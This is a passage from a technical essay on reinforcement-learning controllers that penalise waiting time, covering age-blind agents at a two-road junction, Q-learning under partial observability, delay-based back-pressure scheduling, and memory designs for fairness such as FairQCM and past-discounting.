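Total delay and red-light delay both favour the busy road, but the gap between the two actions is 3.9 for total delay and 10 for red-light delay. Chanloha and colleagues argue that the agent cannot easily tell a good action from a bad one when it receives only total delay.

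The contrast is sharper if another 200 cars are already waiting on the busy road. The total delay is then 209.1 or 213, a difference of less than 2%, while the red-light delay is 3 or 213. The agent's state records only three levels of traffic on each road and leaves out the cars waiting to enter the modelled stretch, although the delay includes them. Variation in the queue that the agent cannot see can easily be larger than the difference its action makes.

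The discount factor in this experiment was 0.005, so the agent gave almost no weight to anything beyond its next decision, 15 seconds later. Most of the benefit of clearing a queue comes after that. The result is good evidence that total delay is a poor signal for a short-sighted agent with a coarse state, but little evidence about a penalty charged while cars wait when γ is near 1. Red-light delay has its own weakness with such a short-sighted agent, which lowers it most by giving the green to the road with more delayed cars. A single car on a side road could therefore wait for as long as the other queue remains longer.

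## What an agent learns when it cannot see waiting times

At the two-road junction, an agent that cannot see waiting times observes "one car" on the side road whether that car has just arrived or has waited 300 steps. Researchers call it perceptual aliasing when different situations produce the same observation. An agent that acts only on the observation must treat both cars alike. It learns one value for each action, averaged over all the waiting times that occurred during training.

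### The best rule for an age-blind agent

With the growing charge, a green for the busy road earns 50 − d and a green for the side road earns −d. An agent that sees only "one car" has two fixed rules to choose from. If it always serves the busy road, the age rises by 1 at every step, and the average reward over the first T steps is

50 − (T − 1)/2.

This reaches zero after 101 steps and −450 after 1,001 steps, and falls without bound. If the agent always serves the side road, the age stays at 0 and the agent earns 0.

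The agent can do better by choosing at random. Suppose it gives the side road a green with probability p at every step. The age is k when the last k greens went to the busy road and the one before them went to the side road, so in the long run

P(d = k) = p(1 − p)ᵏ.

The mean age is then (1 − p)/p. The agent earns 50 in a fraction 1 − p of the steps and pays the mean age on average, which gives an average reward of

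50(1 − p) − (1 − p)/p = (1 − p)(50 − 1/p).

Multiplied out, this is 51 − 50p − 1/p. Its derivative, −50 + 1/p², is zero at p = 1/√50, or about 0.141, where the average reward is 51 − 2√50, or about 36.9. An agent that sees the age does best by serving the side-road car at age 9:

| Rule | Share of greens for side road | Mean age | Highest age | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy road | 0% | Grows without limit | No limit | Falls without limit |
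| Always side road | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side road with probability 0.141 | 14.1% | 6.1 | No limit | 36.9 |
| Side road at age 9 | 10% | 4.5 | 9 | 40.5 |

The random rule gives the side road more greens than the age-aware rule, and the average car waits 6.1 steps instead of 9. But the mean age over time, which sets the penalty, is higher. A car that has waited 100 steps has the same 14.1% chance of a green at the next step as a new arrival. Many greens go to cars that have just arrived, while other cars miss the green many times in a row and accumulate a large penalty. The age is above 30 in (1 − p)³¹ of the steps, or about 0.9%. Total waits have the same distribution, so about one car in 113 waits more than 30 steps.

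### Raising the penalty weight

A designer who notices these long waits might multiply the age charge by a weight c. The average reward becomes 50(1 − p) − c(1 − p)/p, and the best probability is

p = √(c/50)

for any c up to 50. The table shows the best random rule for four weights:

| Weight c | Probability of a green for the side road | Share of greens for busy road | Mean wait | Cars that wait more than 30 steps |
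|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 86% | 6.1 | 1 in 113 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 72% | 2.5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 55% | 1.2 | 1 in 96 million |
| 50 | 1 | 0% | 0 | None |

A heavier weight can make very long waits as rare as the designer likes, but it leaves the busy road with fewer greens. Because the agent cannot see how long a car has waited, the weight gives every side-road car the same higher chance of a green, whether it has waited one step or fifty. The age-aware rule gives the busy road 90% of the greens and still never lets a car wait more than 9 steps.

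### What learning algorithms find

A probability of 0.141 is the best that an age-blind agent can do with the original penalty, but a standard learning algorithm may not find it. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return from taking action a after observation o. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the next action a′.

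Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied this procedure when the observation hides part of the state. They showed that if the agent follows a fixed random rule during training, the estimates converge to values based on averages over the hidden states, each weighted by how often the agent is in that state when it sees the observation. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, proved a more general version of this result. Both papers point out that the learned values depend on how the agent behaved during training, which they do not when the agent sees the full state.

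Their proofs assume a finite number of hidden states, so suppose the age at the junction stops rising at some very high cap. If the agent serves the side road half the time during training, the mean age is 1, and the average rewards are 49 for a busy-road green and −1 for a side-road green. If it serves the side road 5% of the time, the mean age is 19, and the average rewards are 31 and −19. The difference is 50 in both cases. The next observation is "one car" after either action, so the term γ max Q is also the same for both. Q-learning therefore values a busy-road green at exactly 50 more than a side-road green, however often it serves the side road during training, and it learns to serve the busy road forever.

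Raising the penalty weight does not change this outcome. With a weight of c and a mean age of 19, the average rewards are 50 − 19c and −19c, which differ by 50 for any value of c.

Exploration during training can hide the problem. An agent that prefers the busy road but acts at random in 10% of steps gives the side road 5% of the greens. The age is then above 30 in about 20% of steps, which is poor but not disastrous. When the random actions stop after training, the side-road car never gets a green.

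Q-learning goes wrong here because it misses the later benefit of serving the side road. A side-road green at age d sets the next age to 0 instead of d + 1. That saves d + 1 at every step until the next side-road green, which takes 1/p steps on average. The average of d + 1 is also 1/p, so the average saving is 1/p², and the true advantage of a busy-road green is

50 − 1/p².

The advantage is 25 at p = 0.2, so the agent should serve the busy road more often. It falls to zero at p = 0.141, which matches the earlier calculation, and to −50 at p = 0.1, where the agent should serve the busy road less often. But the saving comes only after the next observation, and Q-learning gives that observation the same value whichever action led to it.

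Algorithms that add up rewards over many steps can detect this saving. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that when the agent sees only part of the state, Q-learning often performs poorly, while Sarsa(λ), which traces rewards back over many earlier steps, often performs very well. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, designed a method for random rules. It follows the current rule and adds up the rewards that follow each pair of observation and action, measured relative to the average reward. It then slightly raises the probability of the action with the higher total and repeats.

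This method is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum, a rule that no small change can improve, even if a very different rule would be better. At the two-road junction, the average reward has only one local maximum in p, so the method should settle there, near 0.141.

The exact cancellation in Q-learning happens only at a junction where the observation never changes. On most roads the queue grows during a red light, so the next observation depends on the action, and Q-learning can learn at least part of the penalty for making cars wait. The junction most resembles a quiet side road where one car waits alone.

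### Random rules in general

If the agent sees the full state of a Markov decision process, some fixed rule is always optimal, so choosing at random brings no benefit. Singh and colleagues showed with a very small example that this does not always hold when states are hidden.

The example has two hidden states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns R and moves the agent to the second state, while B costs R and leaves it where it is. In the second state the roles of A and B are reversed. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

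| Rule | Return |
|---|---|
| Best rule with full information | 10 |
| Alternate between A and B, starting with the wrong action | 8 |
| Choose A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| Always A or always B, starting with the right action | −8 |

An agent that always chooses the same action earns 1 at best and then loses 1 at every later step. Random choice avoids this but earns nothing. Every return is proportional to R, so increasing R widens these gaps without limit. Singh and colleagues conclude that the best random rule can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed rule and arbitrarily worse than the best rule with full information.

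"Arbitrarily" refers to the absolute size of the loss, which also depends on the units of reward. The result means there is no general guarantee that hiding a little of the state reduces reward only a little, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large. At the two-road junction, the best random rule earns 9% less than the age-aware rule, while the better of the two fixed rules earns nothing.

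Random choice helps only because the agent lacks memory. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain that an agent that remembers all its observations and actions loses nothing by using a fixed rule, even if it never sees the full state. They also give two conditions under which an agent can replace the whole history with a smaller summary without any loss:

- The summary and the action determine the expected reward.
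- The summary and the action determine the probabilities of the next summary.

The observation "one car" meets the second condition, because the next observation is always "one car", but it fails the first, because the expected reward depends on the age, which the agent cannot see. An agent can therefore predict its next observation perfectly and still lack the information it needs to predict its reward.

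Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, calculated how much randomness a memoryless agent may need. A fixed rule assigns one action to each observation. If U observations are ambiguous, meaning that each can come from more than one hidden state, and there are A actions, then some optimal memoryless rule adds at most

U(A − 1)

further actions to these assignments. At the two-road junction U is 1 and A is 2, so the rule needs one extra action, which is the single probability p. In one of their examples, a robot in a maze senses only the walls around it. Two places look alike, but the robot should go east from one and west from the other. Any fixed rule leaves it circling forever, whereas a random choice eventually takes it to the goal.

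The bound is most helpful when few observations are ambiguous. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) likewise states that the more an agent knows about the state, the less random its best rule needs to be. If a traffic signal observes queue lengths but not waiting times, almost every observation except an empty junction is ambiguous, so the bound does little to narrow the search.

According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), finding the best random memoryless rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

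Changing the rule at one observation also changes how often each hidden state occurs, so it may raise the discounted value of one observation and lower that of another. Singh and colleagues found cases in which no single rule is best for every observation by discounted value. They recommend average reward, which gives each rule a single score. They also proved that the sum of the discounted values, each weighted by how often its observation occurs, equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the two measures rank the rules in the same order.

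### The last packet problem

Starvation under a rule that ignores ages is well documented in wireless networks. Packets in these networks travel from node to node over radio links. Nearby links interfere with each other, so a scheduler must choose which links may transmit in each time slot.

Back-pressure is a classic rule based on queue lengths. For each stream of packets, or flow, it subtracts the queue length at the next node on the route from the queue length at the current node. It then activates the set of non-interfering links whose differences have the largest sum. The rule is throughput-optimal, meaning it keeps the queues stable under any load strictly within the network's capacity.

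*Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (Ji, Joo and Shroff, 2010) describes the last packet problem, which occurs when a flow ends. The flow's last packets sit in a short queue that never grows, because no more packets arrive behind them. The scheduler keeps choosing links with longer queues, so these packets may wait a very long time. The throughput guarantee doesn't prevent this, because a few stranded packets don't make a queue unstable.

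Ji and colleagues kept the structure of the rule but replaced queue lengths with delays. Let Wₖ be the time since the oldest packet in a flow's k-th queue entered the network, with W₀ = 0. The delay assigned to the queue is

Vₖ = Wₖ − Wₖ₋₁,

and the weight of the link leaving it is Vₖ − Vₖ₊₁. Suppose that the oldest packet at the source entered the network 500 slots ago and the oldest at the second node 520 slots ago. Then V₁ is 500, V₂ is 20 and the first link has a weight of 480. If neither packet moves for 100 slots, V₁ rises to 600 while V₂ stays at 20, so the weight rises to 580. It continues to rise until the link gets a turn. Ji and colleagues proved that the delay-based rule is also throughput-optimal for flows with fixed routes.

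The first comparison of the rules used a simulated network of seven nodes and six links. A short flow of ten packets started at time 0 and had to cross two links. Two long flows, each also crossing two links, received an average of three new packets per slot throughout the million-slot run. The network could have handled up to 4.44 packets per slot on each long flow, so it was not overloaded. Under the queue-length rule, several packets of the short flow got stuck, and the age of the oldest one grew linearly with time. Under the delay-based rule, the short flow's delay stayed close to zero.

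The second simulation used a grid of 16 nodes and 24 links with nine flows. Eight received packets steadily. The ninth received a batch in about one slot in a hundred and contributed about 1% of all packets. Ji and colleagues averaged ten runs of a million slots at each load level.

Both rules gave similar average queue lengths and handled the same range of loads. In the ninth flow, however, the mean delay and the delays of the slowest 1% and 5% of packets were substantially lower with the delay-based rule. This flow was so small that the difference hardly showed in the network-wide average.

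Choosing the best set of links at every slot can take too much computation, so the researchers also tested a simpler version that picks links one by one, starting with the highest weight. They used a ring of six nodes with two flows and an arrival pattern designed to cause trouble. In ten runs of ten million slots, the simpler queue-length rule became unstable as soon as arrivals exceeded 0.33 packets per slot on each flow. The simpler delay-based rule remained stable up to about 0.38, and both full rules up to about 0.5. In these tests, using delays did not reduce the traffic the network could carry.

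The experiments show that a rule can be optimal for throughput and still leave a packet waiting indefinitely, and that adding ages to the same kind of rule removes the problem. But none of these schedulers learns, and the comparison doesn't show that every age-blind agent will starve short queues. An agent trained with a growing penalty could learn to serve short queues at random, as at the two-road junction.

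### Queue length as a substitute for age

One could reply that a controller rarely needs ages because long queues and long waits usually go together. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this claim as part of their analysis. If packets keep arriving at an average rate λ, then for large queues and delays

q ≈ λV.

The same relation holds for a lane of cars that leave in order of arrival. Every car behind the first arrived after it, so the number of cars behind it is about λ times its wait in seconds. If a car arrives every five seconds on average and the first has waited a minute, about twelve cars will be behind it. With random arrivals that number typically varies by three or four, so an agent that sees the queue can estimate the longest wait as roughly 40 to 80 seconds. This may well be accurate enough on a busy road.

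On a quiet road, queue length is a poor guide to waiting time. If a car arrives every 100 seconds on average, there is a 55% chance that no second car arrives within a minute of the first, and a 5% chance that none arrives within five minutes. A queue of one could therefore mean a wait of a few seconds or several minutes. When arrivals stop altogether, as they do after the last packets of a flow, the queue length doesn't show how much longer the wait has become.

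Queue length is least reliable as a guide to waiting time for the entities most at risk of neglect. A controller that favours long queues will tend to neglect short ones, and the length of a short queue indicates little about how long its entities have waited.

### Memory of past actions as a substitute for age

An agent could also work out the ages from what it has done. At the two-road junction, an agent that counts the steps since the last side-road green can earn the full 40.5 without observing the road. A fixed timetable of nine greens for the busy road and one for the side road gives the same result.

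Sinha and colleagues studied such timetables in an example where actions have predictable effects. An agent moves along an endless row of cells, each with one of two colours. In every cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent can't tell from the colour alone which action is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that remembers its past actions gets a return of 10, and the best fixed rule based on colour gets 4.022.

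They then let the rule change with the time step in a repeating cycle. The best three-step cycle gets 7.479 and the best nine-step cycle gets 9.607. The best ten-step cycle gets only 8.810, because it cannot reproduce the nine-step one. A simple clock can therefore recover most of what the agent loses by forgetting its actions, if the cycle has a suitable length.

This works because nothing in the example happens by chance. Suppose instead that the side road is empty after each green, that a car then has a 5% chance of arriving at each step, and that no detector covers the road. After 20 steps of red, there is a 36% chance that nobody is waiting and a 23% chance that a car has been waiting for at least 15 steps. The agent has taken the same actions in both cases, so it cannot tell the cases apart by remembering its actions.

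If every green clears the road, the time since the last green is still an upper limit on how long any car has waited. A maximum red time can therefore prevent very long waits without measuring them. If a green lets only some of the cars through, the others may wait through several reds, and the limit no longer holds.

Random arrivals are much less of a problem if the agent observes them. When a detector shows a car arriving on an empty road, an agent with memory can start timing the car's wait from that moment. If cars leave a lane in the order they arrived, the agent can track every car's wait by remembering each arrival and departure.

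Without such a detector, even an agent with perfect memory can only assign probabilities to the possible ages. Sinha and Mahajan note that an agent can base optimal decisions on these probabilities, called its belief state, but needs a model of the system to compute them. At the junction, the agent would have to know the 5% arrival rate.

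## Adding waiting times to the state

If sensors register each arrival and departure, the designer can record how long each entity has waited and give that information to the agent. These times are simple to track, but the number of possible states grows very quickly.

### The construction

The state contains a list with one entry for each waiting entity, giving its age d and its class, such as the lane a car is in. The rest of the state contains anything else that matters, such as the signal phase. Each step has four stages:

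1. The agent observes the state and chooses an action.
2. The entities that the action serves leave the list.
3. The age of every entity still on the list rises by 1.
4. New arrivals join the list with age 0.

The penalty for the step is the sum of the charges c(d) = C(d) − C(d − 1) over the entities that remain after stage 3, so an entity served at age w has incurred C(w) in total.

Here is an example with a server that handles one job per step and the penalty C(w) = w + w², which gives c(d) = 2d:

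| Step | Ages before the decision | Job served | Charge | Arrival | Ages after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 4, B: 1 | A | 4 | C | B: 2, C: 0 |
| 2 | B: 2, C: 0 | C | 6 | None | B: 3 |
| 3 | B: 3 | B | 0 | D | D: 0 |

Job B had already incurred a charge of 2 when it reached age 1. With the 4 and 6 in the table, its total is 12, which equals 3 + 3².

The current list and the action determine the charge and, together with the new arrivals, the next list. Two histories that lead to the same list therefore have the same future, provided the rest of the state contains whatever else affects arrivals and service. This holds for any penalty C(w), because each charge depends only on an age in the list.

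The rest of the state depends on the system. It must include each entity's class if the classes differ in cost or service time. If a job occupies a server for several steps, the state must also include the remaining service time or, if that is unknown, the time already spent on the job. The elapsed time can be left out only if it doesn't change the chance of finishing in the next step.

At a traffic signal, the phase also affects how much ages rise between decisions. In the simulated junction of Raeis and Leon-Garcia, the agent normally decides every 5 seconds, but after a phase change it waits 10 seconds before deciding again. The ages must therefore rise by the elapsed time rather than by a fixed amount per decision.

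Arrivals can also depend on hidden conditions. Raeis and Leon-Garcia generate bursts of traffic on the minor roads with a process that switches on with probability 0.02 and off with probability 0.28. In another test, cars arrive at a rate of 0.25 per second for the first 500 seconds of every 2,000 and at 0.1 per second for the rest. Even with a complete list of ages, an agent can't be certain whether a burst is under way or when the next surge will come. In the second test, adding a clock to the state would supply the missing information. Without the clock, the transitions are not Markov, even though the penalty is.

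### How many states there are

Suppose ten entities are waiting and each has an age from 0 to 60. If the state records which entity has which age, there are 61¹⁰ possible states, or about 7 × 10¹⁷. If the entities are interchangeable, only the collection of ages matters, and the number falls to about 397 billion. A table with one four-byte value for each of these states and each of two actions would need about 3.2 terabytes.

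Summaries make the state much smaller:

| Description of the ten ages | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Age of each identified entity | About 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| All ages, with interchangeable entities | About 397 billion |
| The same, with ages capped at 20 | About 30 million |
| Number of entities in each of four age bands | 286 |
| Sum of the ages | 601 |
| Longest age | 61 |

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state, so it can take the ten ages as ten inputs. It still has to learn from a tiny fraction of the possible lists of ages and generalise to the others.

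### What the summaries lose

A cap treats all ages above some limit as equal. This loses nothing if the penalty per step stops rising at the cap, as it does when the penalty is 1 for every step beyond K. A squared penalty keeps rising past the cap, and the agent cannot observe the ages that determine it.

The loss from capping the age may still be small. Suppose the agent at the two-road junction sees ages 0 to 4 exactly and all higher ages as "5 or more". Its best fixed rule serves the side road at age 5 and earns 39.2 per step. With full information, the best rule waits until age 9 and earns 40.5. If the agent instead serves the side road with probability 0.33 at each step once the age reaches 5, it earns 39.9, but the wait then has no upper limit. With a cap of 9 or more, the agent can follow the full-information rule and loses nothing.

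Counts per age band don't show the differences in age within a band. If one band covers ages 16 to 30, a squared penalty with α = 2 is 63 for a car of age 16 and 119 for one of age 30. The agent also can't tell that the older car will enter the next band in one step and the younger one in fifteen.

The longest age identifies the most urgent case but not how many others have waited almost as long. One car aged 60 with nine new arrivals gives the same longest age as ten cars aged 60. Elevator buttons give a similar summary, because a controller can record when someone first pressed a button but not how many people have joined them since. In some systems, though, the longest age in each class is enough to choose the best action.

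A designer can also record how much service each road has received. Raeis and Leon-Garcia do this in a second controller, which tries to divide service between the two roads in fixed proportions. Its state includes a running balance δ, updated by

δ′ = δ + B × (T_NS/φ_NS − T_WE/φ_WE),

where T_NS and T_WE are the numbers of cars that cross in each direction during the step, φ_NS and φ_WE are the intended shares, and B is 1 if both roads have traffic nearby and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the total queue length plus 0.01|δ|.

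In their simulation, this controller kept the flow on the major road steadier than two conventional controllers did when traffic on the minor road surged, and average waits were shorter on both roads. However, δ contains no individual waits, and the state counts only the vehicles within 40 metres of the junction. The penalty covers the whole queue, so the state doesn't fully determine it when a queue is longer than 40 metres.

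### Queue length and summed ages

For the squared penalty w + αw², the queue length q and the summed ages D determine the present charge, q + α(2D − q), but not the next one. If one entity of age h leaves and nobody arrives, the new sum is

D′ = D − h + (q − 1),

because each of the q − 1 remaining entities becomes one step older. The value of h is not in the summary. When the oldest entity leaves first, h can be anything from the average age, D/q, up to D itself.

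Two queues can both have q = 10 and D = 300 but different individual waiting times. In the first, one car has waited 300 steps and nine have just arrived. In the second, all ten have waited 30 steps. With α = 2, the charge before the green is 1,190 for both queues. After the oldest car leaves, it is 27 for the first queue and 1,107 for the second. An agent that sees only q and D must assign the same value to a green light in both cases, although the green lowers the charge far more in the first.

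Adding the oldest age to the summary supplies h for the next departure but not for the one after that.

### Networks for a changing number of entities

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the list of ages changes in length. The simplest solution is to reserve a fixed number of slots, say 20, and mark the unused ones as empty. The network has no place for a twenty-first entity. Unless the designer sorts the list, it may also have to learn that two cars with ages listed as 10 and 50 are equivalent to two listed as 50 and 10.

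Another solution is to apply the same small network to each entity and add up the outputs. A second network chooses the action from this total, which has the same size for any number of entities and doesn't depend on their order.

The summaries above are special cases of this design. If the small network outputs 1 and d for each entity, the totals are q and D. If it outputs 1 for ages within a band and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of entities in that band. Taking the maximum instead of the sum gives the longest age.

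Adding d² as a third output separates some queues that have the same q and D. For example, two cars aged 10 and 50 have the same total age as two cars aged 30, but their squared ages add up to 2,600 rather than 1,800. In general, the sums of d, d², and so on up to the qth power determine all q ages, so a sum can in principle preserve the whole list. A trained network may not find such a complete summary, but it can learn one that suits the penalty.

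Attention is a variant that weights the entities unequally. The network calculates the weights from the entities' features, so one car that has waited a very long time can count for more than many recent arrivals. If the agent must choose one job from a queue, a shared network can also score each job, and the agent serves the one with the highest score.

### Fairness as a function of history

Ages are a special case of the memory that Alamdari and colleagues add to the state. In their model, a function U calculates the status of each stakeholder (an affected person or group) from the full history, and a function W combines these statuses into one fairness score. For waiting patients, U could give each patient's age and W could be minus the sum of the squared ages.

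The timing of the assessment matters. In one of their examples, 80,000 vaccine doses go to two countries over four months. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in the last two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans end with 40,000 doses each, but after two months of the first plan A has all 40,000 delivered so far and B has none. The paper defines four kinds of fairness by when the assessment takes place:

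| Kind of fairness | Time of assessment | Example for hospital waits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Once, at the end | At the end of the year |
| Periodic | Every p steps | Every month |
| Anytime | At every step | Every day |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds | After every hundredth operation |

A penalty applied throughout the wait corresponds to anytime fairness, while a penalty applied at departure resembles bounded fairness with departure as the condition. Periodic fairness, assessed every p steps, needs a counter from 0 to p − 1 in the state to track when the next assessment is due.

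Alamdari and colleagues also proved that a finite memory can make a status function Markov if and only if the function is what they call value-regular. A value-regular function has finitely many possible values, and for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the history one event at a time.

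An age capped at 60 meets the condition because an automaton with 61 states can count up to the cap, but an uncapped age doesn't because it has infinitely many possible values. A quantity with only a few values can also fail. Whether road A has had more greens than road B is a yes-or-no question, but answering it requires tracking the difference, which can grow without limit. Alamdari and colleagues note that real policies may not run long enough for this to matter.

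Even if the added memory makes the state Markov, the best policy may still depend on more history, such as the worst score so far when the objective counts only the worst score in a run. Standard learning methods work when the objective is a discounted sum of per-step scores, because each score then acts as an ordinary reward.

### Learning from memories that did not occur

A larger state usually requires more training, because the agent has to visit more combinations of values. The FairQCM algorithm of Alamdari and colleagues reduces the training needed by using each real experience several times. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s with memory m and arrives in s′. The designer knows the rule μ that updates the memory, so the algorithm can calculate what the new memory and reward would have been with a different starting memory m̃. It then makes a Q-learning update for the imagined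 experience as well as the real one.

Suppose the agent at the two-road junction gives the busy road a green light when the side-road car has age 3. The reward is 47 and the next age is 4. The algorithm can also add the experience for age 20, with a reward of 30 and a next age of 21, without making any car wait that long.

This is valid only if the memory doesn't affect what happens in the environment. If drivers become more likely to run a red light or turn back as they wait, an observation at age 3 gives the wrong probabilities for age 20. The algorithm must also choose the imagined memories before it observes the outcome of the action. In the paper's example, adding experiences only after a lottery win would make winning seem more likely than it is. The tabular version converges to the optimal values with this precaution and the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration.

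### Comparing forms of memory

The main experiment of Alamdari and colleagues simulates a doughnut shop with five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8 at each step, and the agent gives one doughnut to one customer. If that customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is

log(U₁ + 1) + … + log(U₅ + 1),

where Uᵢ is the number of doughnuts customer i has received. Twenty doughnuts shared equally give 8.0, and twenty for one customer give 3.0.

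The researchers compared several memories in agents that use deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning with neural networks:

- "Full" stores every customer's count.
- "Min" subtracts the smallest count from all of them.
- "Reset" returns all counts to zero whenever they are equal.
- "RNN" has no explicit record. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal values from one step to the next and learns how to update them.
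- FairQCM stores the full counts and adds 32 imagined experiences per step.

"Min" and "Reset" keep track of whose turn it is, but they discard part of what determines the reward. The counts 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 21, 20, 20, 20, 20 look the same to an agent with the "Min" memory, although the reward is 0.7 for the first and 15.3 for the second.

FairQCM reached the highest fairness scores over ten runs of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The recurrent network did better than some of the explicit memories and learned sooner to avoid wasting doughnuts. FairQCM also came first in a smaller version with three customers, 12 steps per episode and a table of values.

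A second experiment simulated loans to four people in two groups over 40 steps. The fairness score was minus the difference between the numbers of loans to the two groups, and the bank also had to make a 10% profit. The "Min" memory subtracts the smaller total from both totals, which leaves their difference unchanged, so the fairness score can still be computed exactly. FairQCM used this memory and again scored highest, and every method reached the profit target.

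The comparison between FairQCM and "Full" in the doughnut shop is the most informative, because both store the same counts but differ in their use of imagined experiences. However, FairQCM also learned from 2,048 stored experiences at a time, compared with 64 for "Full", so it used much more computation per update. *Remembering to Be Fair Again* (Nagy, Chanchu and colleagues, 2025) is a later reproduction study of this work.

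For a waiting penalty, a recurrent network is most useful when the sensors detect arrivals and departures but the designer can't reliably convert them into ages. The network has to learn from rewards which events to remember and for how long, whereas an explicit age is correct from the first step of training. The experiments had episodes of at most 100 steps and didn't involve waiting times, so they offer little evidence about whether a network can remember a car that arrived thousands of steps ago.

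### Memories that grow with time

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) allows the designer to judge fairness over any chosen period of the history. This limits how far back the assessment reaches, but the agent still needs a record of that period. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades gradually. It replaces the running total of what each person has received, Z′ = Z + u, with

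Z′ = γₚZ + u,

where u is the latest benefit and γₚ is a number below 1 that discounts the past. If u is never more than 1, the total can grow forever, but the fading memory never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ). A plain average also stays within bounds, but updating it requires the number of steps so far, which grows forever too.

They tested the idea with ten people and two items to hand out at each step. Two of the people consistently benefited more from the items, so an agent maximising only total benefit would keep choosing those two. The reward weighted the change in fairness at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. They trained each agent for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran each configuration ten times.

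The agent with the running total learned fair policies for episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with a fading memory still learned fair policies at that length, although the best γₚ depended on the measure of fairness. A value of 0.9 was enough when the measure was based on everyone's total, but 0.99 was needed when it was based only on the worst-off person's.

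Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure of the running total to its growing range. The fixed training budget may have made the problem worse, since a million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. The budget cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the fading memories were tested with the same one.

This problem affects ages less because they disappear at service. If the controller serves everyone within 60 steps, no age exceeds 60, however long the system runs. The problem remains for quantities that never reset, such as the balance δ or the total waiting time on a road since the start.

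A fading memory would also be a poor substitute for an age, because it stays bounded by making very long waits almost indistinguishable. With γₚ = 0.99, a car that has waited 300 steps has a faded age of 95, and one that has waited 600 steps has a faded age of 99.8.

### Errors, unfamiliar ages and scaling

Errors in measured ages distort a growing penalty more than a flat one. Suppose a car waits 60 steps but the sensor detects it 10 steps late. A flat penalty totals 50 instead of 60, which is 17% too low. With a squared penalty and α = 2, the total is 5,050 instead of 7,260, which is 30% too low. If a simulator calculates the reward from the true ages while the agent sees the measured ones, the penalty is correct but the agent's state no longer fully determines it.

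Raeis and Leon-Garcia show how to estimate the summed ages when sensors measure only queue lengths. While a road has a red light, no cars leave, so the sum rises by the current queue length at every step. If each new car counts as age 1 in its first step, queue lengths of 2, 3, 3 and 5 give summed ages of 2, 5, 8 and 13.

The method resets the sum to zero at every phase change. This is harmless if each green clears the road. But if four cars have waited 40 steps each and miss the green, the estimate counts them as new arrivals at the next red. It therefore underestimates the waits of cars that miss a green, which are often the ones a fairness penalty is meant to help.

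After training, an agent may also meet ages it has never seen. To speed up learning, Raeis and Leon-Garcia could end a training episode early if queues exceeded 100 vehicles, since an untrained agent could get stuck in heavy congestion. The agent therefore gets little or no experience of such congestion. If an accident later causes a longer queue, the network has to extrapolate, and nothing guarantees that it will give an age of 1,000 more urgency than an age of 100. Imagined experiences like FairQCM's could cover high ages in training, provided that drivers behave the same way however long they have waited.

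Unscaled inputs cause problems even within the range seen in training. Ten cars that have each waited 60 steps give q = 10 and D = 600. If a network receives both numbers unscaled, changes in D can affect its output far more than changes in q during early training. Dividing each input by a typical maximum puts them on a similar scale. Ages with no clear maximum may need a transformation that compresses high values, such as a logarithm, which still increases with every step but makes the difference between 500 and 510 very small.

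*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem in which queue lengths can grow without limit. Deep reinforcement learning agents trained to keep the queues short often let them grow out of control. The researchers transformed the state and used a cost that accounts for whether the system is moving towards or away from short queues. On queueing networks and traffic signals, this approach was competitive with strong methods that know in advance how the system behaves.

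## When the oldest wait in each class is enough

A complete list of ages makes any waiting penalty Markov, but the list has no fixed length. Queueing researchers face the same difficulty when they look for the best order to serve jobs that are penalised more heavily the longer they wait. Under some conditions, the age of the oldest job in each class can replace the list.

### Jobs whose cost rises with age

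Suppose one server handles several classes of jobs. In each class, jobs arrive at an average rate λ, and the server finishes them at an average rate μ while it works on them. A job of age d adds a holding cost of c(d) per unit of time until the server finishes it, so its age here keeps rising during service. The aim is to minimise the long-run average total cost. The holding cost is a continuous version of the charge per step, and if it never falls with age, the accumulated cost C(w) is convex.

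When holding costs are constant, the best policy is the cμ rule, which always serves the job with the highest product of holding cost per minute (c) and service rate (μ). This product is the expected reduction in holding cost per minute of work. For example, a job that costs 2 per minute to hold and takes one minute on average scores 2, so it is served before a job that costs 3 per minute and takes three minutes on average, which scores 1.

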